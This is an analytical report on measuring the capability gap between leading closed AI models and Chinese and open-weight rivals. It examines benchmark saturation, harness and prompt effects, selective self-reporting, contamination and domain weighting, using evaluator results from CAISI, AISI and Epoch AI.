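The pattern could also arise because the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are held out. If DeepSeek had trained on the public tests, or on very similar tasks, its scores would be inflated on all the benchmarks except these two. Public tests on which neither model is near 100% should help to separate this explanation from the ceiling effect, but their results conflict. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds are only 1.5 times DeepSeek's, and the ceiling doesn't explain this small gap, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 90%.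 On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, the ratio is 5.1.

SWE-Bench Verified could also have a small ratio because of its mix of tasks. If a benchmark combines very easy tasks with nearly impossible ones, two models can differ on only a few of them. To separate these explanations properly, CAISI would need a held-out test that is easy for both models, and its suite doesn't have one. The ceiling effect explains most of the contrast between mathematics and the two held-out tests, but not the small gaps on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience.

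### Why the lag depends on the threshold

In principle, saturation shouldn't change a lag, because a lag doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If a leader gains one logit every six months and a follower repeats its path exactly six months later, the follower reaches 50%, 95% and 98% six months after the leader does.

In practice, analysts have to allow for noise, and many count the follower as having caught up once it is within a few points. With a tolerance of three points, the same six-month lag gives these results:

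| Leader's score | Score that counts as matching it | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 5.3 months |
| 95% | 92% | 3.0 months |
| 98% | 95% | 0.3 months |

Removing the tolerance makes the lag correct on average but very noisy. On a 60-question test, the standard error of one model's score equals about 1.5 months of progress when the score is 50%, 3.6 months at 95% and 5.5 months at 98%. A threshold near the middle of the scale therefore measures the lag much more reliably than one near the top.

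A saturated benchmark stops recording the leader's progress. If the leader reaches 100% in January and the follower does in July, their scores are equal in July, however much the leader has improved since January.

Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, a second-hand summary of FrontierMath results, reports that the gap becomes more obvious as problems get harder. A ceiling effect on the easier problems would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness at hard mathematics.

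### What a change of scale can repair

Converting percentages to logits undoes the squeezing, because a lead of one logit is then the same size on every test. It also magnifies random errors near a perfect score. On a test of 60 questions, getting 31 right instead of 30 raises a model's estimated ability by 0.07 logits. Getting 59 right instead of 58 raises it by 0.7, and getting all 60 right makes it infinite.

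An item response model avoids infinite estimates by combining many tests, but it can't recover information that the answers don't contain. In CAISI's version, each question contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it, and the standard error of the estimated ability is

SE = 1/√(n × p(1 − p))

for n equally hard questions. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and only about 0.02 when p is 98%. Sixty questions that a model solves 98% of the time therefore reveal about as much about its ability as five that it solves half the time.

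*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds a more general model on the same idea. A question separates the best models most when its difficulty equals their ability, and less the further its difficulty is above or below that level. As models improve, the useful part of a benchmark shrinks to its hardest questions. Esposito and Zhang expect replacements to become steeply more expensive because few experts can write questions that hard, but their model assumes this rather than deriving it.

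Faulty questions further limit how well converting scores to odds corrects for saturation. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that solves 99% of the sound questions scores about 96%, and one that solves 97% of them scores about 94%. The first model's odds of solving a sound question are about three times the second's, but the ratio calculated from their scores is only about 1.5.

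### How long a benchmark lasts

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models on each leaderboard with the standard error of that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap/SE)²)

The index is 1 when the models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high. The share with a high index was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but only four had private test sets.

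The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond count as 14. If GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first and fifth on that test, with CAISI's scores, the index would be 0.75, compared with 0.02 if all 198 questions were counted. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is more robust than the share above any given threshold.

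FrontierMath Tier 4 went from too hard to too easy in 14 months. Epoch AI published the results in the middle of the table below in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The first and last scores come from QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology news site, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

| Model | Date | Score | Version of the test |
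|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Part of the last jump comes from corrections to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update removed 7 problems and corrected 12 others. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 unpublished problems, or 38%. If it had failed all 7 removed problems and could now solve all 12 corrected ones, its score on the new version would be 73%. The update could not have raised its score further, so Astra's score still represents a large improvement.

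The test separated developers poorly even in the middle of its range. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 9, a difference of 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, so the leading developers were all within half a percentage point of one another. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own context-management features, so whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the harness.

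A benchmark's useful life also depends on its slope, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly. If the frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, its score rises from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI, which has a steep curve, and in two and a half years on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. But a shallow curve makes a given lead harder to see.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to make new benchmarks so hard that frontier models start between 0.1% and 10%. This should make a benchmark last longer, but it creates a floor effect in the first months. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, now has that problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ran five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems. A two-problem lead wouldn't be statistically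 significant even over a rival that solved none.

### Adding harder tests to an index

Adding a hard test to an index based on a weighted average can increase the measured lead, even if neither model has changed. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 2 points on CAISI's three mathematics sets. Adding PortBench with equal weight raises the lead to 10 points.

In an item response model, a harder test gives a more precise estimate of the gap than near-perfect scores do, and the new estimate can be larger or smaller. It can also change which model is ahead. GPT-5.5 scored 5 points above Claude Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond but 16 points below it on ExploitBench, the hacking test that CAISI added in July.

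The first estimates after an index adds new benchmarks are the least reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the scores on them are still near zero, where the curve is flat. The first model to do well on a new benchmark may then be rated too highly, which would exaggerate its developer's lead until more models have results. Such additions are frequent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks in July, seven of which feed into the ECI.

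### Linking old and new tests

Evaluators link an old test to a new one through models that have taken both, so the link is only as reliable as those models' scores. Suppose each test has 60 questions and only one model has taken both. If it scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is about 0.5 logits. If it scores 98% and 5%, the error is 1.1 logits, which is larger than the gap between the two imaginary models at the start of this section. A reliable link therefore needs tests that overlap in difficulty, or many models that have taken both.

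Evaluators keep old tests that no longer separate the leaders. CAISI's July fit includes six older benchmarks that don't appear in its table of results. Epoch AI collects scores on older tests from developers' own reports, and says that a wider range of difficulties makes its estimates more precise.

Evaluators can also rerun old models after changing a test, but this takes time and they often rerun only some. When Epoch AI corrected a faulty Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it tested the new version only on models that had scored over 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it and gained about 2 percentage points, while weaker models could not gain anything.

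Leaders and followers become harder to compare when leaders stop reporting results on the tests that followers still use. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 gave no scores for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models have their strongest results on those two benchmarks. Without a newer test that both groups have taken, an analyst can't tell from the published scores how far behind the Indian models are.

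## How do self-reporting, benchmark choice and contamination change the gap?

The first scores for a new model usually come from its own developer, which chooses the benchmarks and the settings and often runs its rivals' models too. A developer can improve its apparent position in four ways, with or without meaning to:

- It can publish the benchmarks on which its model does well and leave out the others.
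- It can run its model with a favourable prompt, harness or token budget.
- It can train the model on the test questions or on close imitations of them (contamination).
- It can take less care in running a rival's model than in running its own.

Leaders can do all of this as well as followers, so self-reporting can make the gap look larger or smaller.

### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, compares V4 Pro with five rivals on 22 benchmarks. CAISI concluded from these scores that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

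The two suites share only GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. DeepSeek's table leaves out ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the three tests on which V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 most. DeepSeek couldn't have run PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks private, but it could have included a public hacking benchmark.

The six-month difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates exaggerates how much DeepSeek understated its lag. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* interprets the report as a concession that V4 matched models about half a year old. Even among the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, Claude Opus 4.6 beats V4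 Pro on 13 of the 21 that have scores for both. CAISI's suite adds two to five months to the lag DeepSeek claimed.

CAISI's chart also sharpens the contrast by showing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks next to only those tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses the whole suite.

According to CAISI, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out only 19 days before GLM-5.2. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

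### The 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3

Moonshot published 35 benchmark results with Kimi K3. scaling01 sorted them by subject:

| Subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Vision | 12 |
| Agent tasks | 12 |
| Coding | 8 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 |

Vision and agent tasks make up 24 of the 35 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks tests cyber skills, biology, chemistry or work with very long texts, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Someone who took the 35 as a fair sample of what models do would conclude that Kimi K3 was slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

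Kimi K3 is weak in two of the missing subjects, mathematics (as its FrontierMath results showed) and cyber skills. ExploitBench has 41 tasks that involve attacking the software inside the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average.

Omitting a benchmark does not prove that a model is weak in that area, though. Moonshot's later model card lists 45 benchmarks, including a test of reasoning over long texts on which Kimi K3 has the highest score of the six models. The card still has no dedicated cyber benchmark. Moonshot also acknowledges in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis reached much the same ranking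 with its own tests. Moonshot's scores therefore seem sound, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a measure of general ability.

### A gap of 3% and a gap of 28%

Outside analysts also choose benchmarks. The gap of about 3% that China Daily reported in October 2026 matches a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis described in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That percentage appears to come from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

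In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* quoted Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47, or 28% lower, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Anthropic had released a stronger model by then, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its benchmarks, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the new ones, such as a test of how often models invent facts.

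Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index in July, 3 points behind the leader, but its successor scored 10 points less in November, so the index itself had clearly changed. The gap therefore grew from 3 points to 18 partly because the leaders made real progress and partly because the index measured something different.

### Harnesses, prompts and budgets

A comparison of the two benchmarks that DeepSeek and CAISI share shows how much the settings matter:

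| | V4 Pro, DeepSeek's table | V4 Pro, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's table | Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.6% | 73.6% | 80.8% | 79% |

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, the scores hardly differ. On SWE-Bench Verified, which requires an agent that can edit files and run commands, V4 Pro scores 7 points lower in CAISI's version and Claude about 2 points lower, so Claude's lead grows from almost nothing to about 5 points. DeepSeek used its own harness and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI used a standard agent from the British testing software Inspect and a fixed token budget, and says these differences probably explain why its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Either DeepSeek tuned its harness to its model or CAISI's harness suits DeepSeek's model badly, and the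 two scores aren't enough to tell which.

A prompt can matter as much. In CAISI's mathematics tests, a prompt from Z.ai made a difference of 5–10%. DeepSeek also used a special prompt for mathematics with V4 Pro in its strongest setting, asking for a rigorous proof as well as an answer.

*JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, includes a direct test of harness effects. Its creators ran the same models with two general-purpose harnesses and, where possible, with the developer's own:

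| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 70.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 96.8 | 96.3 | 84.9 | 74.7 |
| Developer's own | 97.0 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 43.9 |

Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 points in the Terminus-2 harness and by 11 in mini-SWE-agent, but trails it by 1 when each model runs in its own developer's harness. GPT-6 Astra's score changes little between harnesses, partly because it is so near the maximum. A developer's harness doesn't always give its model the best score. Kimi K2.6 loses more than 25 points in Moonshot's harness, perhaps because Moonshot had by then adapted it to newer models.

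The largest effect of this kind is in GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% without OpenAI's context-management features and 99.9% with them, so it leads Claude Opus 5 by 33 or 70 points, depending on which score is used. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true only of the 99.9% score.

A customer who buys the model along with those features does get the better performance that the higher score reflects. But a comparison between developers has to use either models in the same harness or complete products, each with its own harness. Comparing one developer's product with another's bare model measures neither the gap between models nor the gap between products.

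### Running someone else's model

Evaluators can also change the gap by how they handle models they didn't build. DeepSeek left some scores for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank because their developers' services were too busy to respond, and it left GPT-5.4 out of its long-text tests for a similar reason. Leaving a score blank is better than reporting a bad one, but it reduces the number of tests on which a rival can win.

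A model's safeguards can also distort the measured gap by lowering its score. On SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, Moonshot AI reports 42% for Kimi K3 and 35% for Claude Fable 5. According to a footnote in the model card, Claude "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which apparently means that its safeguards switched the work to a weaker model. If Claude got no credit for any of those tasks, it scored 54% on the rest. That figure is an upper limit, but it means the safeguards could account for all of Kimi K3's lead.

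CAISI, by contrast, ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off in its July evaluation and in its joint cyber tests with Britain's AISI, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public can't use those versions. Moonshot's method is appropriate for choosing a product and CAISI's for estimating what a developer has achieved, but Moonshot's makes the American lead look smaller.

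Moonshot treated its rivals fairly on some benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it used each rival's best published score from any harness. On another coding benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, so Moonshot's harness gave it no real advantage.

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and some hosts do it badly. Evaluators with private tasks, such as METR, often rely on a third-party company to run these models. A software fault or a compressed copy of the model can then lower the score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoids this by downloading the weights of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and running them on servers it controls. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, but only because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its own users.

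Hosting also limited the tests of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment before Moonshot released the weights, and could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider confidence interval than their estimates for the other models.

### Public and private benchmarks

Independent analysts compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, to see whether it matters that developers can read the public ones. Their results are based on about 110 threshold crossings.

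Open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. The analysts suggest that developers of open models remove test questions from their training data less thoroughly, tune their models to the tests, or both. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

That may well be right, but public and private benchmarks differ in other ways too. The analysts checked who had run each benchmark, and whether the scores were independent and comparable:

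| Verdict | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, comparable settings | 3 | 3 |
| Mostly, with a caveat | 2 | 5 |
| Largely self-reported or not comparable | 4 | 0 |

The four benchmarks with the least reliable scores are all public, so favourable settings could produce part of the four-month difference even if nobody had trained on a test. The difference might also arise because open models are weaker at reasoning, since the three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests are all private and have the longest lags.

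Some of the private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its test sets semi-private because testing a closed model requires sending the puzzles to its developer. If closed developers benefited from either kind of access, their models reached each score earlier than they would have without it, and the measured lag of open models on private benchmarks is too long. Poor hosting of open models would also make the measured lag too long, and such hosting problems are most likely on private benchmarks.

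The analysts also relied on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which crossings to discard because an untested model had probably crossed earlier. They overruled Claude several times, always to include a crossing it had rejected. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the closed developers in the comparison. There is no sign that this affected the results, and the analysts published the reasons for each decision.

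How much contamination would it take to produce a difference of four months? Suppose a model can truly solve a share p of the questions and has also memorised the answers to a share c, chosen at random. Its score is then

score = p + c(1 − p)

because memorised answers help only on the questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. Take a follower that can solve 60%, and a leader whose odds of success grow by a factor of e (one logit) every six months.

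| Share of answers memorised | Follower's score | Reduction in the measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | None |
| 10% | 64% | 1 month |
| 36% | 74% | 4 months |

If the leader improves faster than this, the same amount of memorising hides fewer months of the gap. A developer that accidentally left a few test questions in its training data would therefore gain far less than four months. Training data could explain the whole difference only if the model had memorised test questions on a large scale or been trained on close imitations of them. Training on imitations improves performance on that kind of question without making the model as good at other work. The difference between public and private benchmarks is best treated as the combined effect of contamination, tuning, self-reporting, subject and hosting.

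### How evaluators detect contamination

The most direct way to check for contamination is to write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible and compare the scores. If a model does much worse on the new test while its rivals do not, it was probably trained on the old test or something like it. The comparison with rivals is essential because the new test may be harder.

CAISI's results allow a rough version of this check. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, but only PortBench is private. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, which looks suspicious. It looks less so beside OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini:

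| | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | 41% | 44% |

GPT-5.4 mini scores slightly below DeepSeek's model on PortBench. It would probably be clearly ahead if contamination had raised DeepSeek's public score but not OpenAI's. This suggests that PortBench is hard for models of this strength, whichever country they come from. It doesn't rule out contamination of DeepSeek's score, because OpenAI may have trained its model on similar material and DeepSeek's PortBench score has a standard error of 5 points.

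Evaluators can also use questions that didn't exist when the developer trained the model. *JFinBench* draws on the latest certification exams and can be updated as new ones appear. DeepSeek's own table includes a mathematics contest from February 2026, two months before V4 came out. V4 Pro scored 95.2% on it, against 96.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4. Unless DeepSeek added the problems late in training, V4 Pro's strength in contest mathematics is real. Such a test soon becomes less reliable, because the next generation of models may have been trained on it.

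A third approach is to audit the benchmark. OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-Bench Verified, published an audit in February 2026 and declared that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. It found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed, and judged that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

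Those percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that fixed every bug correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. In DeepSeek's table, four models from four developers score between 80.2% and 80.8%, as expected if they were all near such a limit. But Claude Mythos Preview scored 90% in CAISI's tests. Either some correct solutions pass the faulty tests, or the model had seen the official fixes, which pass every test. An auditor can look for signs that a model has seen the official fixes by checking its answers for details of them that nobody could infer from the problem.

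The audit found contamination in frontier models generally, so it isn't evidence that only followers benefit. If the leader's and followers' models were trained on the same test problems, their scores all rise towards the same ceiling and the gap shrinks.

### Who does the measuring

Nearly everyone who measures the lead has an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also sets rules on Chinese companies' access to chips. It announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks". Its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking includes a "CCP alignment score" for how often a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, which is reasonable to measure but unrelated to capability. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, meanwhile covered the 3% gap prominently.

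An American official might prefer either answer, since a long lag suggests that export controls are working and a short one can justify stricter controls. Qian argues that fear of losing a race makes people in the US overreact to selective evidence that China is catching up. Companies have mixed motives too. OpenAI's audit casts doubt on its rivals' scores as well as its own.

An evaluator's stake in the outcome is a reason to check its results, but not enough to reject them. CAISI has published results unfavorable to American companies. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics sets, by 93.1% to 91.8%, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

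An evaluator that fixes its set of benchmarks in advance, as CAISI says it did, can't drop tests because it dislikes the results, but its initial choice of tests can still be biased.

An evaluator can check that it is running a model properly by reproducing a score the developer has published. CAISI did this for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, and for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics contest. Because these are question-and-answer tests, they would reveal a badly hosted model but not a poorly suited harness. V4 Pro's 7-point shortfall on SWE-Bench Verified shows that the check is needed on that benchmark too.

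Equal budgets stop one model from simply working longer than another. CAISI counts

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

and allows 500,000 of them per task on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and takes in 10 million altogether, because it rereads its notes at every step, has used 492,000.

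Comparing models at an equal number of tokens favours those that need fewer tokens to reach an answer, as scaling01 thinks American models generally do. A comparison at equal spending would instead favour the cheaper model. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost an average of $0.04 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, so a user could run DeepSeek's model 26 times for the price of one attempt by OpenAI's.

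## Can there be one lead when models are strong at different things?

Even when every score is accurate and every model runs under the same conditions, two developers can each be ahead at something. Take two imaginary ones:

| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80% | 60% |
| Developer B | 70% | 75% |

B leads by 72.5% to 70% if the two domains count equally, but A leads by 76% to 71% if coding counts for 80% of the total. A leads whenever coding's weight is above 60%. A software company could reasonably set the weight above that level and a mathematics department below it, and further testing of the models would not show which of them was right.

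### When weights can't change the order

Let d₁, d₂ and so on be one developer's advantage over another in each domain, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the domains' weights, which add up to 1. Then

overall gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

A single lead calculated as a weighted average of the domain gaps always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If one developer is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one, no weights can put it behind. If each developer is ahead in some domain, the overall leader depends on the weights.

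CAISI's July 2026 results contain examples of both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on all nine benchmarks, so GPT-5.5 is ahead whatever the weights. The size of its lead still depends on them, because the gap is less than 1 point on two of the mathematics sets and 36 points on PortBench, the private programming test. (The smallest gaps are within the margin of error, so a rerun might reverse them.)

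Even within software engineering, whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 leads depends on the benchmark. Claude scores 87% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, but 61% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench. Claude has the higher weighted average only if SWE-Bench Verified gets more than 74% of the weight.

A model that leads however the domains are weighted may not do so once another domain is added. For example, CAISI's nine benchmarks don't cover vision or web design. If GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 at either, adding that domain would allow some weightings to put GLM-5.2 ahead.

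### Lags by domain

Evaluators have measured how far open-weight models trail in several domains:

| Domain | Open model | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, long multi-step tasks | GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
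| Overall | Best open models, on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly | Best open models | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Open models are closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall on CAISI's figures, but they seem to be further away on Epoch AI's. Much of this contradiction probably comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for its overall lag, which lets an open model count as having caught up without scoring higher than the closed one. If it had to score higher, the overall lag would be six months, about the same as Epoch AI's cyber lag. The estimates also cover different models and tests, so the table is poor evidence that open models are further behind in one domain than in another.

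It is tempting to read an overall lag as the average of the lags in each domain, but it can be shorter than all of them. Here is an imaginary case:

| Model | Released | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, strong at coding | 10 months ago | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Closed, strong at mathematics | 8 months ago | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Closed, strong at both | 2 months ago | 80% | 80% | 80% |
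| Open | Today | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The open model is 10 months behind in coding and 8 months behind in mathematics, but only 2 months behind on the average. The lag on the average is shorter because closed developers first achieved the two skills in separate models.

The overall lag can't be longer than every domain lag, though. A model that matches the follower's average must match or beat the follower in at least one domain, so the follower must be at least as far behind in that domain as it is overall. If GLM-5.2 is six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, it is probably at least six months behind in another domain. That domain is most likely software engineering, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old.

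### AISI's cyber study

One of the two kinds of test AISI used is a set of narrow tasks, each of which tests one skill, such as cryptography, at one of four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks are suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require ten years' experience. AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could include results from older models. Each model had five attempts at every task.

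GLM-5.2's average success rate was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. A plain average gives more weight to easier tasks, because 43 of the 70 tasks are in the lower two of the four difficulty levels and only eight are in the top one. But AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to the two older models at all four levels, so weighting the levels differently should give much the same lag.

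The other tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a sequence of steps without help. AISI estimates that the 32-step range it reports on in detail would take a human expert about 20 hours. It ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which left it about level with the older Claude Opus 4.5.

Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thinks the longer lag on long tasks fits the idea that open models look strong but "lack a bit of the generalization magic juice" of closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. The difference between four and seven months is also just the difference between two consecutive versions of Claude Opus, released about ten weeks apart, so a few more or fewer steps on the range could have changed it.

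The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro support Clark's view better. On the narrow tasks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best closed model at cyber tasks even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on the cyber range was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months.

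AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan. In the second case, the range would partly measure a general weakness at long tasks, which would also affect the model's programming and office work. The ranges have no active defenders, so they don't show how far a model would get against a well-protected company.

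AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The true lag may therefore be a little shorter than it reported. AISI also warns against generalizing these results to other domains.

### Epoch AI's tests of hacking and furniture assembly

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which applies a version of the ECI's method to cyber benchmarks only. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on this index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

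Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the first version of the Cyber ECI, which combined about fifteen benchmarks. These include AISI's narrow tasks and two of its ranges, so the index and AISI's study partly rest on the same tests. Many other scores come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on some benchmarks, and set it at 65% for ExploitGym because the remaining tasks are probably impossible.

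Even "cyber" covers more than one skill. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding weaknesses in software and exploiting weaknesses that someone has already found, and its index mostly measures exploitation. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI couldn't say how far ahead the model was at finding weaknesses, because the best models had nearly saturated every suitable benchmark. Reported discoveries jumped after the model's launch, but companies spending more on the search could have caused that.

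Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show how much the choice of cyber benchmark matters. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3, the Chinese model, leads by 0.7 points on CyberGym but trails by far more on the other benchmark. It would lead on a weighted average of the two only if CyberGym had more than 97% of the weight. Epoch AI also suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, in which case the 0.7-point lead means very little.

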